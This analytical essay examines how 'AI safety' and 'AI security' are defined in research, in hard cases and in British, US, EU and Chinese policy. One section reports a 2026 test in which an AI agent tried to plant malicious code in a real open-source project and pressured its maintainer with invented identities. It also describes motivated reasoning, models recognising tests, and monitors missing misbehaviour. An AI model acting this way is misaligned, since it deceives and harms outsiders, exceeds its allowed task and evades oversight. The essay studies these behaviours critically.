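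The most important reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but think models have barely improved in the worst case. How much this matters depends on the harm. If the hospital's filter improved from 99% to 99.9%, an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed 0.5 times on average instead of five, but would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a big improvement for scam emails, because every blocked message may save a victim, but one success could be enough if the attacker wants instructions to make a biological weapon.

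Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are exposing a real weakness or trying to advance the science. A vague definition of harm is acceptable when exposing a weakness, since a serious flaw is worth reporting even if nobody can measure it exactly. For work meant to advance the science, they want narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress.

### Security as somebody else's job

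Many people who build models know little about these attacks. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 machine-learning practitioners in 2020, and 24% had heard of none of the four kinds of attack described in the survey. Yet 65% called securing their models important or very important, and those who said so knew no more than the rest. People in academic research scored about the same as people in industry. Practitioners in general may well know less than these respondents, because the invitation said the survey was about security and privacy, which probably attracted people already interested in those subjects.

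Interviews by Mink and colleagues with 21 data scientists and engineers help to explain this. Nearly half of the interviewees had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. One said that computer science and cybersecurity were "completely separate fields". Others assumed that the security team, the web developers or the company's owner would deal with any attack. One offered colleagues a treat for breaking his team's model. This is close to red-teaming, but the interviewees mostly used such tests to find accidental errors. They usually judged their models by accuracy, and some would not accept a defence that reduced it.

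Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, so their results may not apply to university researchers. More recent studies have also focused on people who build products. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. This evidence is weak because the sample was so small and the link between concern and education in machine learning only just missed significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

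For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Most relied on improvised safeguards and on what their users told them. They at first considered themselves responsible for risks, but then passed much of that responsibility to the companies whose models and platforms they used.

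These developers also counted harmful content and made-up facts as security and privacy risks, while few knew about attacks on the model itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a mistake, but part of it is a disagreement about definitions. Harmful content is a security problem if security includes protecting society from people who produce it deliberately. A made-up fact usually has no attacker behind it, so it doesn't fit any of the three meanings of security.

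## Where safety ends and security begins

The simplest way to separate AI safety from AI security is by intent, with security covering deliberate harm and safety covering accidental harm. Some researchers instead separate the fields by what each one protects, or treat one field as part of the other. The choice of definition hardly matters for a self-driving car that skids on ice. It matters more for a chatbot that a user has tricked, and most for a model that attacks people without anyone telling it to, as one did during a British government test in July 2026.

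### The test of intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff, of Ohio State University, defend this test in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

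A checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from a message, illustrates the difference between safety and security. Suppose a hospital orders 30 tablets from a pharmacy over a noisy line that might change a digit. A very simple checksum adds up the digits, so the hospital attaches 3 + 0 = 3. If noise turns the order into 80, the pharmacist gets 8 instead of 3 and asks the hospital to send it again. But a forger who wants 90 tablets only has to write 90 and attach a 9.

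Stopping the forger requires a message authentication code. A checksum S = C(m) depends only on the message m, and the formula C is public. An authentication code S = MAC(m, k) also depends on a secret key k, which only the hospital and the pharmacy have. The forger can change m but can't calculate the matching S without k.

The example shows why a defence against accidents can be useless against an opponent. It doesn't show the reverse, because the authentication code that lets the pharmacy catch forgeries also catches messages garbled by noise. In machine learning, a defence against attacks rarely provides safety as well. Lin and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

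By their test, safety covers biased results, mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and goals that differ from what people intended. Security covers poisoned training data, stolen models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. One kind of failure can lead to the other. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, the takeover is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure.

### Two disciplines with different aims

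*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first distinguishes the two fields by what they protect. Safety researchers mainly want to protect the world from the system, while security researchers want to protect the system from malicious outsiders. It is a safety failure when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a security failure when somebody corrupts the data the car learns from, even if the car never hits anyone.

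These aims tend to involve different threat models. Safety researchers mostly plan for accidents, and can often estimate from past data how common each kind is. Security researchers plan for opponents who change their methods, so they can learn less from past data. An attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can do it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million attempts. Some people fall in between, such as users who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

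Qi and colleagues don't insist on one definition of either word. They want everyone who manages AI risks to state both aims and plan for both. Their account is harder to apply than a single test, because the aim and the threat model can point in different directions:

| | Nobody is attacking | Somebody is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on the outside world | A car hits a pedestrian in snow | A user gets instructions for making a poison |
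| The system loses something it should protect | A chatbot shows one patient another's test results | A thief copies a model |

Most researchers would call the car a safety problem and the theft a security problem. The poison and the test results are harder to classify because each combines the aim of one field with the threat model of the other.

### One field inside the other

Some researchers treat one field as part of the other instead of drawing a line between them. Hendrycks and colleagues include hidden backdoors and malicious users in a safety research agenda, which makes much of security a branch of safety. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Joseph Thacker that does the opposite, treating AI safety as part of AI security. The Chinese developers who counted made-up facts as security risks used "security" in much the same way.

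Either arrangement settles arguments quickly because the larger field includes everything, but neither helps the hospital choose between a checksum and an authentication code.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. This is a security problem by the test of intent, because the user deliberately got round the safeguards. But suppose another company's chatbot has no safeguards and simply answers the question. That user has not attacked the system, so the answer doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security. It fits their definition of safety only if "unintended" means unintended by the company, in which case the first case would be a safety problem too. They probably didn't want this gap, since they list preventing the misuse of chatbots for disinformation or malicious code as a goal of security.

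Qi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a matter of both safety and security. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work because it protects the public, and stopping attackers from bypassing those refusals is security work because it protects part of the system. Some critics think jailbreaks are unimportant because a chatbot's bomb-making advice is naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has failed even if the advice is useless, and that researchers who learn to protect it now will be better prepared for models whose advice is good. That is a fair reason to study jailbreaks, though any particular jailbreak may still pose no danger.

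An assistant can mistake something it reads for an instruction from its user. An attacker can exploit this weakness with hidden text that makes the assistant do what neither the user nor the developer wanted. That case looks easy to classify because it has an attacker and a victim, but the same weakness can cause trouble without an attacker. Suppose a manager forwards an old email in which she told a colleague to delete a folder, and the recipient's assistant deletes the recipient's own copy. The test of intent puts the attack in security and the forwarded email in safety, although one repair might fix both.

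When the hospital's chatbot shows a woman another patient's test results by mistake, the test of intent makes this a safety problem because nobody is attacking the system. Yet Lin and colleagues' own summary of healthcare puts the privacy of patients' data under security. Qi and colleagues describe security in general as protection from malicious outsiders, but they define confidentiality in a way that a mistake can breach as well as a theft. Language models also memorise some of their training data, so a chatbot could repeat a stranger's phone number in an ordinary answer or give it to somebody who is trying to extract it. For leaks like these, what needs protecting is a better guide than anyone's intentions, because the developer has to keep the number out of the answers in either case.

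Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. The theft is deliberate and harms the developer, so it is a security problem by both intent and aim. It is a harder case for people who count all of security as part of safety, because hardly anyone would say that AI safety had failed if a rival stole the model that a streaming service uses to recommend films. Theft becomes a safety problem when the stolen model can do serious harm. If a criminal gang steals a frontier model, the public may be in danger, because the developer no longer controls what the model does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses the theft of weights together with models that take harmful actions on their own initiative.

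Finally, suppose researchers know that a model tends to describe members of one ethnic group as criminals, and a propagandist uses it to write hundreds of articles. Lin and colleagues call a predictable bias a safety flaw and its exploitation a security risk, so the flaw becomes a security matter once the propagandist exploits it, even though the model hasn't changed. Qi and colleagues' approach works better here. The harm falls on the public, which makes it a safety concern, but the developer needs a security researcher's threat model to deal with it, because a test of average bias might give reassuring results while the propagandist chooses the topics on which the bias is worst.

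### When the attacker is the model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, records that in 10 of 122 runs an AI agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

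In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It also used invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task, and accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and they did not specifically rule out deceiving people. The agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, so they were not rebelling against their overseers. But the model went well beyond the limits of its task, and its overseers learned of this only afterwards.

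Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had not seen a model try this kind of manipulation on real people before, in earlier incidents or in its own tests. It also credited the model with trying permitted methods first.

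Lin and colleagues' test gives two answers here because their definitions don't specify whose intention counts. Neither AISI nor Anthropic intended any harm, so this was a failure of safety, the field to which Lin and colleagues assign systems with the wrong goals. To the maintainer, though, the malicious code and messages from invented people were a deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives hackers, criminal organisations, agents of a state and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries, and doesn't consider whether a model could be one. The incident also falls outside the wording of its security definition, which covers attacks on AI systems, because the target was an ordinary software project.

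If the model can be the adversary, someone has to decide what it intended, which would depend partly on whether it knew its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this for AISI by recreating the episode in simulation. The model often described the maintainer as a fictional part of the exercise. Its reasons for this were poor, and every clearly bad reason they found supported the conclusion that let it continue. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, and it still attacked in the same circumstances.

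Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They accept that their evidence about the cause is indirect and relies heavily on the model's own statements. In a wider set of simulated tests, six of eight recent models sometimes attempted a similar attack. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the others in 32% or fewer.

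Another set of incidents shows how much the intent test would depend on a model's beliefs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A person misled in that way would have a reasonable excuse, unless they ignored clear signs that the victim was real. Courts can often tell which is true of a person, but nobody has a reliable way to do so for a model.

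Qi and colleagues' account fits the incident better. They list AI systems that escape human control among the long-term concerns of safety, because the harm falls on the outside world. Their description of security mentions only malicious outsiders, which doesn't fit a model that its operator has deliberately let in. But security researchers' threat model still applies, because the agent kept looking for ways round obstacles. Preventing such an incident is therefore a safety aim that requires security methods.

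### Treating the model as an insider

Computer security already has a concept for threats from people with authorized access, called insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models with access to secret files much as it treats employees with the same access. The official definition of insider risk quoted in the paper covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a department that adopts this view doesn't need to decide whether a model meant to leak a document. It does need to test the model in conditions like those of its job, monitor it continuously, and keep controls in place in case the model gets past the tests and monitoring.

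The main attraction of this approach is that it avoids the question of intent. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they describe the risk from models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A department can't deter a model with the threat of prison, and it can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, which it can't do with a clerk.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes a model with the wrong goals as an insider threat that needs no outside attacker. It concludes that no test before release can detect such a model, but this follows only from defining the model as one that behaves well until people start using it. People found out that Mythos 5 misbehaved because it did so during a test.

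A stronger reason to doubt tests is that models may recognise them. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often in the simulated scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Monitoring can also fail. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, a monitor that reviewed the model's work afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

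In its October account of the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A security engineer would likewise not rely on a human intruder to behave as expected.

### What the label changes

Whether researchers label a problem "safety" or "security" affects which evidence they accept. Safety researchers usually look at average performance on the inputs they expect, while security researchers usually look at performance in the worst case that the threat model allows.

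One system can fail less often than another in ordinary use but more often under attack. Suppose filter A misses one dangerous request in 1,000 but always misses a particular odd phrase, while filter B misses one in 100 but has no such blind spot. On 10,000 dangerous requests from people who aren't trying to beat the filter, A misses about 10 and B about 100. But an attacker who has found the phrase gets past A every time, while no wording gets past B more than one time in 20.

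Qi and colleagues note that security researchers often dismiss a defence once a single attack succeeds. Security specialists reviewing a conference paper on a filter may reject it because an occasional phrase gets past the filter, while reviewers who work on accidents may welcome a tenfold improvement over another filter. There is little direct evidence on who reviews borderline papers or how much the choice of reviewer matters.

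The label also influences whether researchers publish a flaw immediately. They have little reason to delay reporting that a car's vision fails in snow, but if they find a way to break into a system, they normally tell its maker first. Several security conferences require or encourage this practice. AISI followed it in July, telling GitHub, the website that hosted the project, about the agents' malicious activity before publishing anything. The two then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

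That custom works well when somebody can fix the flaw quickly. It is less clear what to do about the biased model, because publishing the flaw would warn readers but also show propagandists which topics to choose. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because the latter could reveal weaknesses in its own systems.

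Funding can also depend on whether research is labelled safety or security. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a separate programme for defences against attacks on AI. A study of hidden instructions in emails would therefore have suited DARPA, while the accidentally forwarded email would have been a topic for the foundation. Not every funder is so strict, since a "Safety Science" award supported a paper by Lin, Sun and Shroff that is half about security, although they want a clear line between the fields.

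Companies also have a financial reason to describe a failure as an attack. The law is unsettled, but Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it released a model without safeguards and someone was harmed. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm.

### Is the line worth drawing?

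A sceptic could say that the border between safety and security isn't worth arguing over if everyone agrees that developers must both prevent accidents and resist attacks. The same flaw can cause an accident or help an attacker, and the victim suffers equally either way. One repair may deal with both. Even people who define the terms separately tend to bring them back together. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines each word separately and then combines them in a "unified risk framework". Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both end by calling for joint management of the risks.

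The best argument for separate terms is that people forget about attackers when one word has to cover both safety and security. US rules already required makers of medical devices to manage risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Counting words is a crude method because a report can discuss attacks under other names, but the difference is large.

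Two groups can also use "safety" in different senses without noticing. Academics might ask for rules on "AI safety" and expect them to cover attacks, while officials used to the nuclear distinction between safety and security write rules that cover only accidents. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both ideas. A negotiator could agree to talks on "safety" without expecting security to be on the agenda.

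Another reason to distinguish safety from security is that the best protection against accidents may do little against attackers. For example, a watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text or pictures as AI-generated. It helps readers if honest companies use it, but a determined propagandist can remove it by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers may write rules that suit honest users and expect those rules to stop determined deceivers too.

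These replies justify asking how every system behaves in ordinary use and what a determined opponent could make it do, but not sorting every incident or researcher into either safety or security. The test of intent helps engineers decide which dangers to plan for, but it is much less useful for classifying an event afterwards, especially if the only evidence of intent is a model's own account of itself.

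AISI could have asked before July what a capable agent might do with an open internet connection, without first deciding whether models can have intentions. It had judged the connection an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

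## How governments use the words

The institute that ran the July test began in 2023 as the British government's AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. Yet in September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed what newspapers called a safety accord, which covers many of the same dangers.

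### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

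Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a "Fairness Innovation Challenge", and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he added that risks could come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

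Kyle used "security" very broadly. He mainly meant protecting society from people who use AI to do harm, but his letter also covered models that cause harm without anyone misusing them. The test of intent would put those models under safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call everything on his list AI safety. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking and poisoned data, but Kyle's examples did not include protecting models. The new name therefore describes the institute's subjects no better than the old one did. It better reflects the institute's partners, which include the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

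Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. The government's announcement doesn't mention disinformation, and in it Kyle says the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the institute dropped little of its existing work, and the announcement was mainly a promise about what it would not take on later.

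The announcement also uses "responsible AI" in an unusual sense. It makes national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of Britain's approach to responsible AI development. Research papers consistently use the term to cover fairness, privacy and explainability. The announcement mentions bias only to exclude it, and doesn't mention privacy or explainability.

### The United States drops "safety"

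President Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), had the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

The change soon reached researchers outside government. In 2023, NIST, the US national standards agency, had set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work with its AI Safety Institute on guidelines and standards. In March 2025, the members received a new version of their research agreement. Wired reported, in an article reposted as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, that the new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. It also dropped any mention of tools for tracing where content came from or labelling synthetic content, and asked members to put a priority on reducing "ideological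 bias", with the stated aim of helping people to flourish and the economy to compete.

The trade news site Biometric Update put this more strongly, reporting that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired described a document that omitted the terms, not a ban on using them. A university group in the consortium could presumably still publish a paper on fairness. But researchers who want government partners pay attention to such lists, and this one gave them a reason to describe their work differently.

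The agreement still uses the word "bias", but with a different meaning. Fairness researchers usually mean that a system treats some groups of people worse than others, while the agreement's "ideological bias" refers to a model's political slant. A hiring model that marks women down has the first kind of bias but may have no political slant.

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, and uses "security" in several senses. CAISI would help write guidelines on the security of AI systems, which is close to what researchers mean by the word. It would also test models for abilities that threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable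 risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would check foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. It would also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a trade-policy task outside any researcher's definition of safety or security.

In its 2025 AI plan, the administration went further and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to Brookings. This could directly affect academic research, because Septiandri and colleagues started from that framework when choosing search terms for their count of responsible AI papers. A team that repeated the count with a shortened framework might find fewer papers even if researchers had written just as many.

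NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the NIST AI Consortium now concentrates on measuring AI, encouraging innovation and getting more people to use the technology. It will also promote AI developed in the United States. Some of the older work continues, as FedScoop reports, and one of the six new task groups deals with annotation for AI risks.

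### Two words in one European chapter

The European Union uses "safety" and "security" to mean different things. Companies can follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the code's three chapters, "Safety and Security", applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act. Companies that sign up to the chapter must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

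In the code, safety measures deal with what a model does and what people do with it. A company might filter its training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests, or give a few trusted users access first. Security measures protect the model from theft and from unauthorised access or release. The company needs a threat model that covers its own staff as well as outsiders.

The code treats jailbreaks as a safety problem, because it requires safety measures to withstand users who try to get round them. Under the test of intent, the same jailbreak would be a security problem. The code separates safety from security by what needs protecting, as Qi and colleagues do. But it also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, which makes some misbehaving models a security problem too. Pistillo and colleagues later proposed something similar for models with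 access to American secrets.

A company doesn't have to follow the security rules for a model if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. It doesn't extend to the safety rules, because a model can harm people even if nobody steals it.

Discrimination is not one of the four dangers. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but a model that ranks women lower for jobs falls mainly under another part of the AI Act, which regulates hiring software as a high-risk use.

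### One word in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. Translators of Chinese documents on AI have to choose between the two English words, and they don't always make the same choice.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity published two documents with *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", in the title. The official English title of one is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The other sets rules for chatbots and similar services, and its official English title refers to "basic security requirements". An English reader could easily conclude from these titles that the documents are separate policies on safety and security, written by different kinds of specialist. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translated the phrase in the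 second title as "basic safety requirements".

Neither "safety" nor "security" describes the contents of these documents well. The framework covers biased and unreliable output, attacks on models, theft of models, help with making weapons, and the possibility that people will lose control of AI in the future. The rules for chatbots also cover discrimination, along with content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese company may therefore work on *anquan* by training its chatbot not to criticise the political system, which few researchers elsewhere would call AI safety or AI security.

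The language may also explain why the Chinese developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues counted made-up facts as security risks, since the word *anquan* is ordinarily used for such risks.

The same difficulty arose in November 2026, when China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Readers can't tell from the English word whether companies will have to prevent accidents, keep out hackers or censor what their models write. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is easier to interpret because it describes the danger. Whichever English word the translator chooses, the essay means safety in the sense of preventing catastrophe. It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of evading human limits, and that AI could improve so fast that humanity might not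 survive.

Diplomats can avoid much of the confusion by naming specific dangers instead of fields such as AI safety or AI security. An agreement to test whether models can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on how anyone translates *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds the strongest agreement on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

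### The White House accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI "Innovation and Security". In it he asked federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme, focused on cybersecurity, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. By September several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, and the White House was talking about safety again.

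On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although the term usually means AI that is far more capable than people.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

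- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

Companies must also make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). This would cover the July incident, but not a model that a company built to hack for an army, because that hacking would be intended.

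Safety in the accord therefore has a meaning close to the narrow definition that Silva and Oduro used to count papers, which covers only highly capable systems. Neither news report mentions fairness or privacy among the accord's terms. Most of the dangers the accord names are ones that Lutnick had classed as national security risks 15 months earlier.

| Official text | Main word | Help with weapons or hacking | Models acting against people's wishes | Unfair treatment of groups |
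|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese framework, 2024 | *Anquan* | Included | Included | Included |
| British announcement and letter, February 2025 | Security | Included | Included | Excluded |
| US statement on CAISI, June 2025 | Security | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU code, July 2025 | Safety and security | Included | Included | Not one of the four main dangers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety | Included | Included | Not mentioned in the reports |

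The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His administration has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, so a security official now leads the government's work on what it calls safety.

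The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

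It is also unclear what the auditors will judge. The Straits Times reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, while Mascellino reports that they will assess whether the controls work. An auditor could confirm that a company runs every test on its list without knowing whether those tests would catch a model like the one in July.

### Does a security framing weaken safety?

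The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the British change at once. It saw the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that weaknesses in these systems could themselves threaten national security. Two months later, two of its researchers, Khlaaf and West, published a fuller argument.

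Khlaaf and West start from the nuclear engineer Starr's view that society should decide how much risk to accept. Starr considered it a mark of autocracy for experts to make that decision themselves. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers and some safety organisations now make it themselves, and justify this by citing a race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence.

Khlaaf and West say this has also changed what the technical words mean. In older industries, people first settle how much risk they will accept, and engineers then write a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's published framework used a safety case to help set the limit, which reverses the order. In computer security, red-teaming tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but AI companies use the word for trying to get harmful answers out of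 a model.

The older methods produce numbers that a buyer can check. Safety engineers grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed. Equipment at the lowest of four levels may fail in up to one case in ten, and equipment at the highest in no more than one in 10,000. A filter that stops 99% of forged prescriptions would be on the border between the two lowest levels, although the scale was not designed for attackers who keep trying. Nobody has decided which level a hospital chatbot should reach.

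Khlaaf and West argue that general tests of a model's abilities can't fill this gap, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. An army that relies on general tests may therefore buy a system that fails in battle or gives an enemy new ways to attack, such as poisoning its training data. Putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would then make a country less secure.

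Khlaaf and West also quote the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, who said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. In their view, years of talk about alignment and hypothetical abilities made it easier for Vance to treat safety as an obstacle.

The argument is strong for military systems, because they have a definite purpose that engineers can test against. It is weaker for a public chatbot that a stranger might use to make a poison, because testing what the model can do gives more direct evidence of that risk than a safety case for one particular use. Khlaaf and West accept that careful capability tests can be useful, but they don't count them as safety assessments.

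Their paper also mainly criticises companies and safety organisations, and is less about the renamed institutes than its date suggests. It mentions the British institute only briefly, as an example of a government testing capabilities, which the institute was already doing when it had "safety" in its name. The complaint about who sets the limits fits the White House accord better. That document uses the word "safety", and the companies in the accord will write their own minimum standards.

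One argument for talking about security is that officials can test for threats, such as a model helping an untrained person make a nerve agent, without first agreeing on what fairness requires. They also have agencies that already do related work. Britain's institute can ask the defence laboratory about weapons and the Home Office about fraud, while CAISI can call on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Many university researchers would not be allowed to see the information needed to write a realistic test about biological weapons.

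Political support may matter most. In February 2025, Fortune reported possible deep cuts at the American institute. In June, the institute got a new name and a list of tasks. Writing for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" with support from both parties. The institute might have survived under its old name, but its staff had good reason to avoid the risk.

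A focus on "demonstrable risks" can leave out risks nobody has demonstrated yet. Lutnick's examples in 2025 did not include models that hack without being told to, but by September 2026 the accord had a sentence on that danger. Kyle handled this problem better by asking the institute, in his letter, to prepare for risks whose extent nobody knew.

### Reactions, and what the institutes did next

Most published reactions came from policy researchers and security companies, so they are a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers in general thought. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", UKAuthority reported. In an opinion piece published by Harvard, Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a shift in focus from long-term risk and public accountability to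 innovation and speed.

Others expected little to change. Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". He was more worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. Lutnick complained in a June statement that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security, so the worry was reasonable.

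The British AI Security Institute's research has stayed broader than its new name suggests. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting this to crime or national security. After the July incident, its researchers studied why a model deceived people, which is alignment research by most definitions. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the institute also signed an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. The agreement covers dangerous abilities, tests of safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, which has little to do with crime or espionage.

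CAISI has kept closer to its new description. The Guardian (2026) reported in May that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are the three examples Lutnick gave in 2025.

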